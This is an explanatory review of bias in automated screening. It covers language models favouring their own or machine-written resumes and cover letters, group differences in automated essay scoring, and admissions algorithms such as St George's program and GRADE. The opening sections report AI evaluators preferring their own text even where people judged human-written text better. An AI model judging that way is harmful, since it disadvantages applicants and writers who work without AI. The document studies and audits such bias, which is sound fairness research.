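After adjusting for features such as length and tone, Xu and colleagues found self-preference of 67% to 82% in the five larger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. This is the chance that a model chose its own summary minus the chance that it chose the other one, so 82% means that it chose its own about 91 times in 100. The figure for the smaller Mistral-7B was 28%. The adjustment can't account for everything that makes a summary good, so 18 people also judged samples of the summaries. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own text even when people thought the human-written summary was better.

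Much of this seems to be a preference for machine-written text in general. When GPT-4o compared its own summaries with DeepSeek-V3's, it favoured DeepSeek-V3's. Llama 3.3 70B showed little preference for its own text over the other two models'. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own, by 12% over GPT-4o's and 15.5% over Llama's. But when Xu and colleagues used the human judgments as the standard of quality, none of the three models clearly favoured its own text.

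Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting four applicants for interviews from a pool of five human-written and five machine-written resumes. Across 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. But each pool contained the same five people twice, once with each kind of summary, so differences in experience would determine more of the places in a real pool.

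### Does self-preference persist in newer models?

*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with cover letters. For each of ten jobs, eleven models wrote letters for 50 candidates, and nine of those models scored the applications from 1 to 10. The evaluators saw one application at a time, which is closer to ordinary screening than having to choose between two summaries.

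When the evaluators saw the resume as well as the letter, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points above its average for the same candidates. The figure was 0.19 for GPT-5-mini, 0.14 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and roughly zero for Claude Haiku 4.5. The first three figures overstate self-preference, because the nine evaluators together also scored those models' letters 0.10 to 0.12 points above average. Some newer models therefore still prefer their own letters to other models' letters, but only slightly when they can also see the resume. Pagan and colleagues included no human-written letters, so their experiment can't show whether the much larger preference for machine text over human text has also shrunk.

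Letters from the two models that ran on the applicant's own computer did worst. In the most extreme test, Pagan and colleagues gave the 25 stronger candidates letters by one of these models, Llama-3.1-8B, and the 25 weaker candidates letters by DeepSeek V3.2. When everyone used the same model, about two of the stronger candidates fell out of the top 25 because the letters changed some scores. When the two groups used different models, about two more fell out.

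This may be partly a reasonable response to worse letters, since both local models were small and evaluators strongly rewarded letters that closely matched the job advert. A strong candidate loses as much whether or not the response is reasonable, unless the job involves writing such letters.

### Who loses when access is unequal

Pagan and colleagues argue that the harm falls on poorer applicants, who can't pay for the better models. Payment may matter less than they suggest, since companies also offer free versions of commercial chatbots. If screening models still rate machine-written text higher than human text, the applicants most at risk are those who write without AI, whether because they lack access, don't know how to use it or think it dishonest. Neither study measured which applicants use which tools, so any effect on particular groups is still a prediction.

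Suppose a screen passes 30% of applicants who used AI to write their applications and 20% of equally qualified applicants who didn't. If 80% of one group and 50% of another used AI, the groups' selection rates would be 28% and 25%, an impact ratio of 0.89. That passes the four-fifths rule, even though applicants who wrote without AI were a third less likely to get through. An employer couldn't find the cause without knowing who had used AI, and applications rarely include that information.

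Essay graders could favour machine-written text too. ETS pointed out that many older scorers reward features that AI tools easily improve, and instructed models may also prefer text because it is machine-written. Pagan and colleagues cite an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which language models scored machine-written text above human-written text in several kinds of decision.

Xu and colleagues urge extra caution about grading in higher education, but they tested only resume summaries. Their percentages can't be applied to essays, because a grader usually marks one essay at a time against a rubric. A direct test would have a model mark the same essays before and after AI polishing, and would compare the change in its marks with the change in marks from people who didn't know which version they were reading.

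## Do automated essay graders treat some groups of writers differently?

Automated graders sometimes give a group of writers higher or lower marks than human graders gave the same essays. Most of the measured gaps are small, and their direction varies by system. An older exam engine gave essays from mainland China higher marks than human graders did, while GPT-4o marked Asian American students more harshly than other students. Nearly all of these studies use human marks as the standard, so when people and software disagree about a group, the studies can't show which is wrong.

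### e-rater and East Asian test-takers

ETS built its essay-scoring engine, e-rater, long before today's language models. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2014), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, compared e-rater's scores with human scores on essays from the GRE, an admissions test for US graduate schools. The average scores were almost identical for most groups, but e-rater scored essays from mainland China much higher than people did. This was puzzling because essays from other Asian countries, and even from Taiwan, showed no such difference.

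The problem affected more groups on the TOEFL, ETS's English test for non-native speakers. FutureEd's *New Evidence Affirms Teachers Should Go Slow Using AI to Grade Essays* describes a 2012 study in which e-rater was often too generous to test-takers from mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Korea. Taiwan appears in only one of the two results, so the writers' first language can't be the whole explanation. How people prepare for each test may matter more. One suggestion is that some students had memorised well-structured paragraphs, and that human raters easily noticed when these were off-topic.

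An engine of this kind measures features of the text such as grammar, vocabulary and organisation, and combines them using the weights that best predict human marks (Barkaoui and Woodworth, 2023). Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, found that people seemed to apply rules with conditions, whereas e-rater added up all the weighted features.

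Suppose an invented engine rates four features from 1 to 6 and gives them equal weight:

score = (length + vocabulary + organisation + relevance) / 4

A memorised essay on the wrong topic might get 6, 5, 5 and 1, for an average score of 4.25. An ordinary essay on the right topic might get 4, 4, 4 and 5, which gives the same average. A human rater who never gives an off-topic essay more than 2 would tell them apart. The engine would still be accurate for most groups, because people who write long, well-organised essays usually stick to the topic. But it would score a group too high if many of its members had learned to write long, well-organised essays that don't answer the question. If a fifth of a group's essays were like this, and the engine overmarked each by 2.25 points, the group's average would be 0.45 points too high.

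These errors did not affect GRE test-takers' scores. ETS used e-rater only to check the human score, with a limit on how far the two could differ, and Ramineni and Williamson report that this prevented harm to anyone's score. Bridgeman and colleagues considered the Chinese results another reason to use e-rater this way. If ETS had averaged the two scores, the memorised essay in the example would have received about 3.1, even though a human rater thought it deserved a 2.

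### Small gaps in a trained language model

A language model trained on marked essays can pick up features that correlate with group membership, even without a fixed list of features to score. Kwako and Ormerod's scorer, trained on US school essays, slightly widened the group differences already present in human marks. Girls received higher human marks than boys on average, and among students with the same human mark, the scorer still rated girls 0.06 of a standard deviation higher. That gap was almost as large as the one it produced between White and Black students.

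The estimated gap for English language learners was larger, at 0.10 below other pupils, but it was not statistically significant. The lack of significance is weak evidence of equal treatment, because the estimate was about four times less precise than the one for girls. The study could therefore miss a gap in this group that it would have detected between the sexes.

Kwako and Ormerod also checked whether the numbers that the scorer computed on the way to a mark could be used to predict which group the writer belonged to. For most groups and topics, these numbers were only weak predictors. On one topic, distance learning, they identified English language learners well, with a kappa of 0.75. The scorer therefore had the information needed to treat these pupils differently, although this doesn't establish that the scorer used it.

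Essay length probably explains little of the gap. Longer essays tend to get higher marks and girls tend to write more, but length alone predicted a pupil's sex barely better than guessing.

### English language learners and the size of the training set

A common explanation for bias against English language learners is that developers train scorers mostly on other pupils' writing. *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with BERT, an early language model, on 21 questions from California's grade 8 science test. Human markers had given each short answer 0, 1 or 2 points, typically for correctness. For each question, the researchers trained four versions of the scorer on equally large sets of answers that differed only in who had written them. They then measured the gap between the average scores of English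 language learners and other pupils.

When they had thousands of answers from English language learners, the machine gaps were not significantly different from the human one. When they had only about 200, two of the four versions departed from it:

| Training answers | Median gap (points) | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human markers, for comparison | 0.49 | – |
| Both groups, in natural proportions | 0.47 | 76% |
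| Other pupils only | 0.43 | 74% |
| Both groups equally | 0.37 | 76% |
| English language learners only | 0.14 | 54% |

The version trained without any English language learners' answers reproduced the gap in human scores fairly well, and adding more of their answers made the gap smaller than the human one. This is nearly the opposite of the usual worry. The small gap in the last row isn't evidence of fairness, because that version was wrong almost half the time.

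The equal mix is harder to judge. It narrowed the gap without reducing overall accuracy, which could mean that it corrected a human bias or that it gave English language learners scores that were too high.

The finding of no difference with about 1,000 answers is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Guo and colleagues compared gaps on only five questions at that size. Five differences can have 32 patterns of plus and minus signs, and only two of them are completely one-sided, so the smallest p-value their test could give was 2/32, or 0.0625, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The median gaps were close, however, at 0.28 to 0.34 points for the models and 0.33 for the human markers, so any distortion was probably small.

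Science answers are a favourable case because the mark depends on whether the idea is correct. Essay marks often depend on the quality of the English, so the result may not apply to essays.

### Eleven first languages

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) reports the largest test of first-language bias. Gayed trained a version of Google's Gemma 3 on 480 marked essays, then used it to score 12,100 others from 0 to 5. These were TOEFL essays from 2006 and 2007, with 1,100 by native speakers of each of 11 languages. The public data give ETS's scores only as low (up to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) or high (4 or more). The model's score fell in the same band as ETS's for 78% of the essays.

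Within each band, the model gave higher scores to speakers of European languages (German, French, Italian and Spanish) than to speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The gap was 0.33 points among medium essays, 0.30 among high ones and 0.21 among low ones. This was enough to change an essay's band when its score was close to the edge. Of the essays that ETS had placed in the high band, the model moved 48% of those by Japanese speakers down to medium, compared with 14% of those by German speakers.

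The table shows each language's offset, which is how many standard deviations its essays scored above or below the average for their band. The last column shows how many of those essays ETS had placed in the high band.

| First language | Offset within bands | Rated high by ETS |
|---|---|---|
| German | +0.55 | 61% |
| French | +0.32 | 42% |
| Hindi | +0.29 | 58% |
| Spanish | +0.11 | 42% |
| Turkish | −0.01 | 36% |
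| Italian | −0.01 | 28% |
| Telugu | −0.10 | 32% |
| Chinese | −0.23 | 25% |
| Arabic | −0.24 | 18% |
| Japanese | −0.34 | 17% |
| Korean | −0.34 | 23% |

Gayed ruled out the possibility that the model favoured languages it had seen more often in training. The training set had 56 essays by Korean speakers and 52 by Spanish speakers, yet their offsets had opposite signs. That left him with two possible explanations. The model may react to features of style or grammar that come from the writer's first language and that the rubric doesn't penalise. Or, because the bands are so wide, the European essays may really have been better than the East Asian ones in the same band.

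The second possibility could account for a lot. Suppose that 100 medium essays from a strong group have exact scores of 2.5 (15 essays), 3.0 (35) and 3.5 (50), while 100 from a weaker group are split 40, 35 and 25 across the same scores. The averages are 3.175 and 2.925, so even a perfect scorer would rate the stronger group 0.25 points higher within the band.

The table fits well with the explanation that strong groups also sit near the top of each band. Its two columns of figures have a correlation of 0.94, so the groups that the model favoured within bands are nearly the same ones that human raters scored highest overall. This correlation doesn't rule out bias, since speakers of languages similar to English may both learn English more easily and write in a style that the model favours. Human raters scored Hindi speakers almost as high as German speakers, but the Hindi speakers' offset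 was only about half as large, so overall proficiency doesn't fully explain the offsets.

ETS's exact scores, or a second, independent rating of some of the essays, would largely settle the matter. Gayed points out that a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 that Liu, Qi and Lu tested in 2025 also scored German speakers most generously, so the pattern probably isn't specific to Gemma. But that study used essays from the same collection, with the same wide score bands.

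### A French exam with little sign of bias

In *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026) tested eight trained automated scorers on the TCF, a French test that people take for purposes such as immigration and citizenship. They used 27,683 essays, each with at least two human ratings, and found no bias by gender, type of task or the language the candidate mainly used.

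The researchers found small biases by language and task among the 791 essays on which the two raters were two levels apart on a six-level scale, but some of these appeared in only one of ten training runs. They found no bias on a set of 961 essays that had each been rated by between 9 and 55 people. On that set, the best automated scorer agreed with the pooled human mark slightly better than a single randomly chosen rater did.

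This is good evidence that a trained scorer can score large groups evenly, but it doesn't contradict Gayed's result. The researchers selected the main set of essays to balance seven common languages, including Arabic, Spanish and Russian, and put all the others into a single category. If they used the same categories to look for bias, they could have missed a penalty for Japanese or Korean speakers. A set of 961 essays is also too small to detect a modest gap for a language that few candidates speak.

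Some of the scorer's worst mistakes involved people whom the standard categories would not identify. It relied heavily on spelling and gave the lowest level to some essays that human raters had placed two levels higher for their fluency and sentence structure. One candidate had consistently typed "è" for "e", which the software couldn't handle, although a French reader could follow the text easily. Wilkens and colleagues suggest that the cause was a keyboard problem or an undiagnosed eye condition. Comparing men with women, or Arabic speakers with Spanish speakers, would not reveal a penalty for people with poor sight. The exam's organisers use a scoring engine alongside human raters, who can catch some of these cases.

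### GPT-4o and Asian American students

A teacher who pastes essays into a chatbot is using a model that follows instructions rather than one trained specifically to score essays. FutureEd reports that ETS researchers Mo Zhang and Matt Johnson tested GPT-4o this way on 13,121 essays by US students in grades 8 to 12. The model used the same scoring guide and 1-to-6 scale as the human raters, and it wasn't given the students' race.

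GPT-4o gave every group lower scores than human graders did, with an overall average of 2.8 compared with 3.7. The gap was about 0.9 points for White, Black and Hispanic students and about 1.1 points for Asian Americans. The Asian American average fell from 4.3 to 3.2 but was still the highest of any group.

The extra loss may have more to do with high marks than with Asian American writing. People gave 732 essays a perfect 6, and GPT-4o gave only three. A marker that avoids the top of the scale takes most from the group with the best essays. If GPT-4o's marks rose by only two-thirds of a point for each point on the human scale, a group with a human average of 4.3 would get

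2.8 + 2/3 × (4.3 − 3.7) = 3.2

which is what Asian Americans got. On the other hand, the same squeeze should have cost the lowest-scoring groups less than 0.9 points. White, Black and Hispanic students all lost about the same, so the squeeze explains everything only if their human averages were very close. Comparing students with equal human marks would test this directly: if Asian Americans with a human 5 got lower machine marks than white students with a human 5, the squeeze could not be the reason.

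The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* describes demographic bias as minimal, although Black students got lower scores than Asian students. It also found that ChatGPT gave too many scores near the average.

Other systems have erred in the opposite direction. FutureEd mentions a BERT-based scorer from a 2021 competition that gave Asian Americans higher marks than human graders did for answers about a reading passage. So a school can't assume that a result for one scorer will hold for another.

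### Does the model guess who is writing?

A grader that isn't told a pupil's background might still infer it. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o read 5,592 essays from the public collection that Kwako and Ormerod also used. In separate sessions, they asked it to guess the writer's gender, to guess whether the writer was a native English speaker, and to mark the essay.

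GPT-4o did not guess the writer's gender for 92% of essays, and gender made little difference to its marks. It almost always guessed whether the writer was a native speaker, and was right 82% of the time on average. But only a tenth of the writers were non-native, so answering "native" every time would have been more accurate on five of the six topics. The model must therefore have labeled many native speakers as non-native.

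When the guess was right, GPT-4o's marks differed from the human marks by an average of 0.21 points more for non-native writers than for native writers, on a scale of 1 to 6. When the guess was wrong or missing, they differed slightly less for non-native writers. The essays that are easiest to recognise as non-native are probably those with the most unusual English, and that alone may make them harder to mark, so these results don't show that recognising a non-native writer makes the model mark worse.

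The overall figure also partly reflects how well the model marked essays on distance learning, because two-thirds of the non-native writers wrote about that topic. On two other topics the pattern was reversed, and the writers whom the model had correctly identified as non-native got the more accurate marks.

Yang and colleagues could have tested whether recognizing a writer as a native or non-native speaker itself affects the score by grading each essay twice, once with a line saying the writer was a native speaker and once with a line saying the writer was not. They cite an earlier study by Yancey and colleagues, in which GPT-4 showed no significant bias by gender or first language.

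### PEG against three newer models

Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, compared large language models with Project Essay Grade (PEG), a scoring engine that dates from 1966 and now combines more than 800 language features with machine learning. They used 541 essays by third and fourth graders in one US school district, where English language learners were 32% of one grade and 46% of the other. They tried several kinds of prompt on each model and analysed fairness for the most accurate kind, which included five marked examples.

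The table shows agreement with the human marks, as quadratic weighted kappa.

| Scorer | All pupils | English language learners | Other pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEG | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

PEG had the widest gap between the two groups of pupils, but it also agreed most closely with human markers on essays by English language learners. A school that chose Gemini for its narrower gap would get less accurate marks for those pupils and for everyone else.

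The systems rank differently on other measures of fairness. On a total scale of 6 to 30, PEG's marks were about 0.7 points further from the human mark for English language learners than for others, while the three newer models showed no significant difference. When Huang and Wilson compared pupils with similar human marks, the result was reversed. Being an English language learner explained an extra 0.9% to 1.6% of the variation in the newer models' errors, a small but significant amount, while the figure for PEG was not significant. A vendor of either kind of system could therefore accurately cite a result from this study to claim that its product is fairer.

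### The same argument in different English

Researchers can test for bias without relying on human marks by changing only how an answer is written, much as a correspondence experiment changes only the name on a resume. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote good answers to 20 maths questions, 20 programming tasks and 20 essay topics. They rewrote each one with grammar and spelling errors, in slang, and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. In one maths answer, "subtract 5 from both sides" became "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides". Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B marked every version from 1 to 10, and were explicitly told to judge only the content and ignore grammar, style and informal language.

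Both models marked the rewritten essays down anyway. Slang lowered essay scores by 1.90 points with Llama and 1.20 with Qwen, non-native phrasing by 1.35 and 0.90, and grammar errors by 0.60 and 0.30. In maths and programming, only one of the 12 comparisons was significant, a drop of 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in maths with Qwen.

The contrast between subjects makes sense, since a model can check that x = 4 however the pupil explains it. But the maths answers were also a weak test for bias, because both models gave nearly all of them close to full marks, which left little room for a difference to appear.

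It is also harder to keep an essay's content fixed. Rewriting an argument in slang can blur a distinction or drop a qualification, and a careful human marker might take off marks for that too. Jadhav and colleagues would have a stronger case if people who followed the same instructions had marked both versions. Still, the penalties are large enough that style probably explains some of the loss. They are also much larger than the gaps between real groups in the other studies, because every rewritten essay had the feature in question, while real non-native writers differ widely in how much their English stands out.

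### Is the machine wrong, or the human mark?

When software gives a group lower marks than human graders did, the software may be biased against the group, the graders may have been biased in its favour, or the group's essays may be weaker than their human marks indicate. The third can happen without any bias, through random error in the human marks.

Suppose that one group writes better than another on average, and that a study compares only essays with the same human mark. Some essays got that mark through a lucky or unlucky rater. In the weaker group, an essay with a high mark is more likely to have been lucky, and in the stronger group an essay with a low mark is more likely to have been unlucky. A machine that judged quality perfectly would therefore score the weaker group lower, even among essays with equal human marks. The expected size of this gap is

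gap = (1 − reliability) × difference between the groups' average marks

Reliability is the share of the variation in human marks that reflects real differences in quality. With a reliability of 0.8 and groups that are 0.4 standard deviations apart, random error produces a gap of (1 − 0.8) × 0.4 = 0.08 standard deviations. Kwako and Ormerod found gaps of about that size by race and sex, in the same direction as the differences in human marks, so their results may contain little or no machine bias. Random error could also have added to Gayed's offsets. It can't explain GPT-4o's extra penalty for Asian Americans, who had the best human marks, because it would have raised their machine marks relative to other students'.

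More raters per essay would reduce this problem, because lucky and unlucky ratings cancel out. The French results fit this explanation, since they showed some bias where two raters disagreed strongly and none where at least nine had rated each essay. But extra raters don't help if they share a prejudice. *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring* cites a 2024 study by Wilson and Huang in which an automated system reproduced the bias in human marks but didn't add to it.

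*AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes* points out that a marker's tiredness and impressions of a student can also affect classroom marks. Software that is given only the text can't favour a pupil for good behaviour.

A study that could separate the explanations would need three kinds of evidence about the same essays:

- Marks from many people who don't know who wrote the essay, which would remove most of the random error.
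- A rewritten version of each essay with the same argument in more standard English, marked by both people and software. If the software's marks rose much more than the people's, it would be reacting to language that human raters were willing to overlook.
- A separate measure of writing ability, such as the pupil's results on test questions already known to be fair to each group, or grades in later courses that require writing. If machine marks consistently predicted worse results for a group than its members went on to achieve, and human marks did not, the fault would probably lie with the machine.

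None of the studies above has all three. Even if one did, someone would still have to decide what the mark is meant to measure. Faulty English should lower the mark on a test of English but perhaps not on a history essay, so the same drop in marks could be correct in one exam and biased in the other.

### Comments on a pupil's work

Teachers also use language models to write comments, and may tell the model that a pupil is an English language learner or has a disability. The scorers in these studies could only have inferred this from the text. Jadhav and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which nine models wrote explanations for students with different stated backgrounds, including social class and disability. The models varied the difficulty and framing of the material by group.

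An audit of marks can miss differences in comments, because a model could give two pupils the same mark but different advice. To test the comments, an auditor could attach different descriptions of the writer to the same essay and compare the amount of praise, the number of corrections and how demanding the advice is. Some differences would be reasonable, since a pupil who is learning English may well want more help with grammar. But if that help replaced advice about the argument, the pupil would have less chance to improve the argument.

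## What has happened when universities used algorithms to read applications?

The two best-documented admissions systems copied past admissions decisions. In the 1980s, a London medical school's program lowered the scores of women and applicants with non-European names. The University of Texas used a similar system from 2013, apparently without checking it for such effects. Universities that use newer AI tools say people still make the decisions, but none seems to have published results by applicant group.

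### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1980s, St George's in London had about 2,000 applicants a year for 150 places. A member of staff, Dr Franglen, wrote a program to reduce the work of choosing whom to interview and make the choices more consistent. Lowry and Macpherson (1988) described it in a British Medical Journal editorial, *A Blot on the Profession*. Franglen studied how staff graded applicants and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with theirs. By 1982 it did all the initial selection.

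The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from racial minorities had a lower chance of an interview, regardless of their academic record. Running the program on two forms that differed only in surname would have exposed the fault.

In December 1986, two senior lecturers at the school, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the official body that enforced Britain's race discrimination law. Collier (2020), in *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls that Franglen responded "It used to be worse", which Collier took as confirmation.

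The Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or race. The school made offers to roughly 70% of the applicants it interviewed, so about 42 of those 60 would have received an offer if they had done as well as the others at interview.

Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program introduced no new bias and only reflected the selectors' own. They are probably right about where the bias came from, but with a correlation of 90–95%, the program could still have penalised women more, or less, than the selectors did. After the program took over in 1982, a fair-minded selector could no longer offset a prejudiced one at this stage.

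St George's had a better record than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Nobody knew the share among applicants, so selection rates couldn't be calculated from these figures. The Commission therefore recommended that the national application form ask about racial origin. It also recommended that everyone who uses a program to select applicants find out what it contains. Many staff at St George's didn't know what theirs contained, and those who did had failed to report the bias. According to Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* (1988), a minister told Parliament that the school had accepted that the allegations were proven and had revised its procedures. The school also offered places to three applicants it had previously rejected.

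### GRADE at the University of Texas

In 2013, the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin began scoring applicants for its doctoral programme with GRADE, short for Graduate Admissions Evaluator. As Waters and Miikkulainen (2014), in *GRADE*, explain, the system used past admissions data to predict how likely the committee was to admit each new applicant. It used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability:

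total = baseline + weight₁ × feature₁ + weight₂ × feature₂ + …

chance of admission = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

An applicant with a total of 0 has a 50% chance. If the wording of a reference letter lowers the total by 0.5, the chance falls to 38%.

According to the news site Inside Higher Ed, letters that contained "best", "award" or "research" predicted admission, while "good", "class" and "programming" predicted rejection. The system also sorted universities into "elite", "good" and "other", based on a survey of the department's faculty. It gave each applicant a score out of five and listed the factors that had affected the score most.

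GRADE cut the number of full reviews per applicant by 71% and total reviewing time by 74%. At least one committee member still looked at every application, but sometimes only one did, so an applicant could miss out on a second opinion because of a low score.

In late November 2020, Yasmeen Musthafa, a doctoral student in plasma physics, criticised GRADE on Twitter. Musthafa argued that letters and personal statements give people with weaker grades or from marginalised groups a chance to make their case, and that GRADE removed this chance. GRADE's creators said that when they had included race and gender as features, the model gave both zero weight. They took this as evidence that the committee's decisions were neutral.

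A zero weight on race and gender is weak evidence of neutrality, because it means only that they didn't improve the prediction once the model had the other features. If past committees had undervalued women's colleges, for example, the weight on the "other" tier could reflect that penalty while the weight on gender stayed at zero. Comparing scores across groups would have been more informative, and Manish Raghavan, a researcher on algorithmic bias, was surprised to find no sign that anyone had done so. Steve Rolston, who chaired the physics department at the University of Maryland, doubted that human readers were much of a safeguard, because knowing the algorithm's score would influence them.

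The university gave two reasons for dropping GRADE. In a tweet on 1 December 2020, quoted by the AI Incident Database, the department said it had phased the system out because of its potential to encode bias. A university spokesperson told Inside Higher Ed that GRADE had become too difficult to maintain. According to Texas Standard, the department stopped using it in "early 2020". If so, Musthafa's criticism can't have caused the decision, though it may have affected how the department explained it.

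A model trained on past decisions can at best repeat them, but universities can also use models to predict other things. *Proactive and reactive engagement of artificial intelligence methods for education*, a review, describes models that predict how well applicants would do on a course and whether they would accept an offer. Performance seems the better target, but a university has course results only for people it admitted, much as an employer knows only how its own hires performed. Predicting acceptance helps a university decide how many offers to make, but if the prediction also influenced who got an offer, it could count against applicants who can't come without financial aid.

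### Virginia Tech's second reader

Nobody seems to have a reliable count of how many universities use AI to evaluate applicants, but Bloomberg Law's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) describes departments across the United States adopting it for essays and transcripts. Virginia Tech has explained its system more openly than most. Applicants write four short essays, and two people scored each one until 2025, when an AI model replaced one of them. According to *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* (Gecker, 2025), the university trained the model on past applicants' essays and the scoring rubric. At two minutes per essay and four essays for each of 57,622 applications, the change saves about 7,700 hours, minus the time for any extra readings.

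Virginia Tech (2025) announced that a person and an AI model would each score an essay on a 12-point scale, and that a second person would read it if the scores differed by more than two points. When two people scored each essay, the limit was four points. The university says that it uses the AI model only to confirm the human score and that people make all admissions decisions.

The rule catches large, isolated mistakes, such as a tired reader giving a 4 to an essay that the model scores as a 9. It misses mistakes that the reader and the model share, including any bias the model learned from human scores.

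The rule can also miss a small, consistent bias in the model, even if only the human score counts. The table shows what happens to an essay that deserves an 8 when the model is accurate and when it scores essays from the writer's group one point too low.

| First human score | Accurate model gives 8 | Biased model gives 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Second person reads | Score stands |
| 6 | Score stands | Score stands |
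| 10 | Score stands | Second person reads |
| 11 | Second person reads | Second person reads |

With the biased model, the university accepts the harsh score of 5 but sends the essay with the generous 10 to a second person. If scores are whole numbers and the difference between the human and AI scores is roughly normal, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an accurate model would send about 10% of essays to a second person. The biased one would send about 17% of the affected group's essays, and the first person would have scored nearly all of these higher than the model did. No one would notice the model's bias in the other 83%. If the university averaged the two scores, each of those essays would also lose half a point.

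Virginia Tech could check its records for this pattern by comparing how often, and in which direction, the two scores diverge for each group. Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025) says its researchers rigorously tested the model for accuracy and fairness, but the university doesn't appear to have published results by group.

### North Carolina, Caltech and others

The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill got a much worse reception. In January 2025 its student newspaper, The Daily Tar Heel, reported that the university was using AI to evaluate the grammar and style of applicants' essays, and applicants, parents and students complained in large numbers. The university then updated its admissions website, which says that AI programs provide "data points" about essays and transcripts and that trained people evaluate every application. This description leaves unclear how much a weak grammar score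 counts against an applicant, and such a score could disadvantage people who write in a second language or without AI's help.

At Caltech, applicants who submit a research project upload it to an AI chatbot, which interviews them about it on video, and faculty members review the recording. The admissions director, Ashley Pallie, says the interview tests authenticity, including whether the applicant shows joy in the project. It may well expose students whose consultants did the work, but applicants could also seem less authentic because they are nervous or the software misunderstands their speech. To check for this, Caltech would need to compare both the chatbot's questions and the faculty's ratings across groups. No such comparison seems to be public, nor do any results by group for North Carolina.

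Other universities use AI for more routine work. Georgia Tech introduced a tool that reads transfer students' transcripts, and Stony Brook University has tested AI summaries of essays and recommendation letters. Summaries can introduce bias too. When language models summarized resumes, they sometimes assessed the same candidate differently if the name was changed.

### Personal qualities in 150 words

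The most detailed evidence on how a model scores different groups of applicants comes from a research study, *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions* (Lira, Gardner and colleagues, 2023). It used 309,594 US applications from 2008–09, each with an essay of up to 150 words about an activity or job. Research assistants and admissions officers read 3,131 of the essays and marked which of seven qualities each one showed: prosocial purpose (wanting to help others), leadership, teamwork, learning, perseverance, intrinsic motivation and pursuit of goals. The researchers then trained versions of RoBERTa, an early language model, to predict these judgments.

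The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.74 with the research assistants' judgments and 0.62 with the admissions officers'. Lira and colleagues also calculated the correlations separately for each demographic group. For example, the correlation with the research assistants' judgments was 0.74 for female applicants and 0.73 for male applicants. Between 9% and 13% of the comparisons between groups showed a significant difference, and about half of those differences favoured the disadvantaged group.

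Lira and colleagues also compared average scores, which can show a penalty that doesn't affect correlations because it lowers every score in a group by the same amount. Most groups differed very little. The main exception was that women scored 0.26 to 0.28 standard deviations higher for prosocial purpose, in line with the human ratings.

The human ratings are an unreliable standard, though, because admissions officers often disagreed about the same essay. Their agreement was 0.60 for prosocial purpose but only 0.15 for pursuit of goals, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The models could also be badly wrong about unusual sentences. One gave a very high score for prosocial purpose to a sentence about donating heroin to a children's shelter.

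The scores for the seven qualities helped only slightly in predicting who would graduate within six years. Predictions based on them ranked a student who graduated above one who didn't about 56 to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding test scores, activities and family background raised this to 69%. Most of the seven qualities still improved the prediction a little after the researchers adjusted for the other factors, and they helped equally across groups.

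Sidney D'Mello, one of the researchers, said in CU Boulder's *Should AI read your college essay?* that no college was using the tools and that they should never replace admissions officers. The results also come from essays written long before applicants could ask a chatbot to add signs of leadership to them.

### Traces of family income

In *Essay content and style are strongly related to household income*, Alvero, Giebel and colleagues (2021) found much stronger links between essays and family background among nearly 60,000 people who applied to the University of California in November 2016. They combined each applicant's four essays and measured their content as a mixture of 70 topics, which software had identified from words that tend to occur together. For style, they counted 89 features, such as commas, verbs and long words.

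The topics explained 16% of the variation in household income and the style features 13%, compared with 12% for scores on the SAT, the standard US admissions test. Richer applicants wrote more about research and human nature, while poorer ones wrote more about tutoring and managing their time. Topics also explained 49% of the variation in SAT scores. So a university that drops the SAT to reduce the influence of family income may bring some of it back by relying more on essays.

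The results don't show that admissions officers reward these differences, because Alvero and colleagues had no data on essay ratings or admissions decisions. The topics also left 84% of the variation in income unexplained, so nobody could reliably infer a particular applicant's income from them.

Lira and colleagues think their results differ mainly because personal qualities are spread more evenly across groups than topics and vocabulary are. The essays they studied were also much shorter and all about activities. If they are right, what a university trains a model to predict matters a great deal. They also trained a model to predict graduation directly from the essays, and it did better than the seven qualities. Given one student who graduated and one who didn't, it ranked the graduate higher about 63% of the time. But students whose parents had degrees were more likely to graduate, so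 such a model could learn to reward signs of an educated family. The researchers didn't report whether theirs did.

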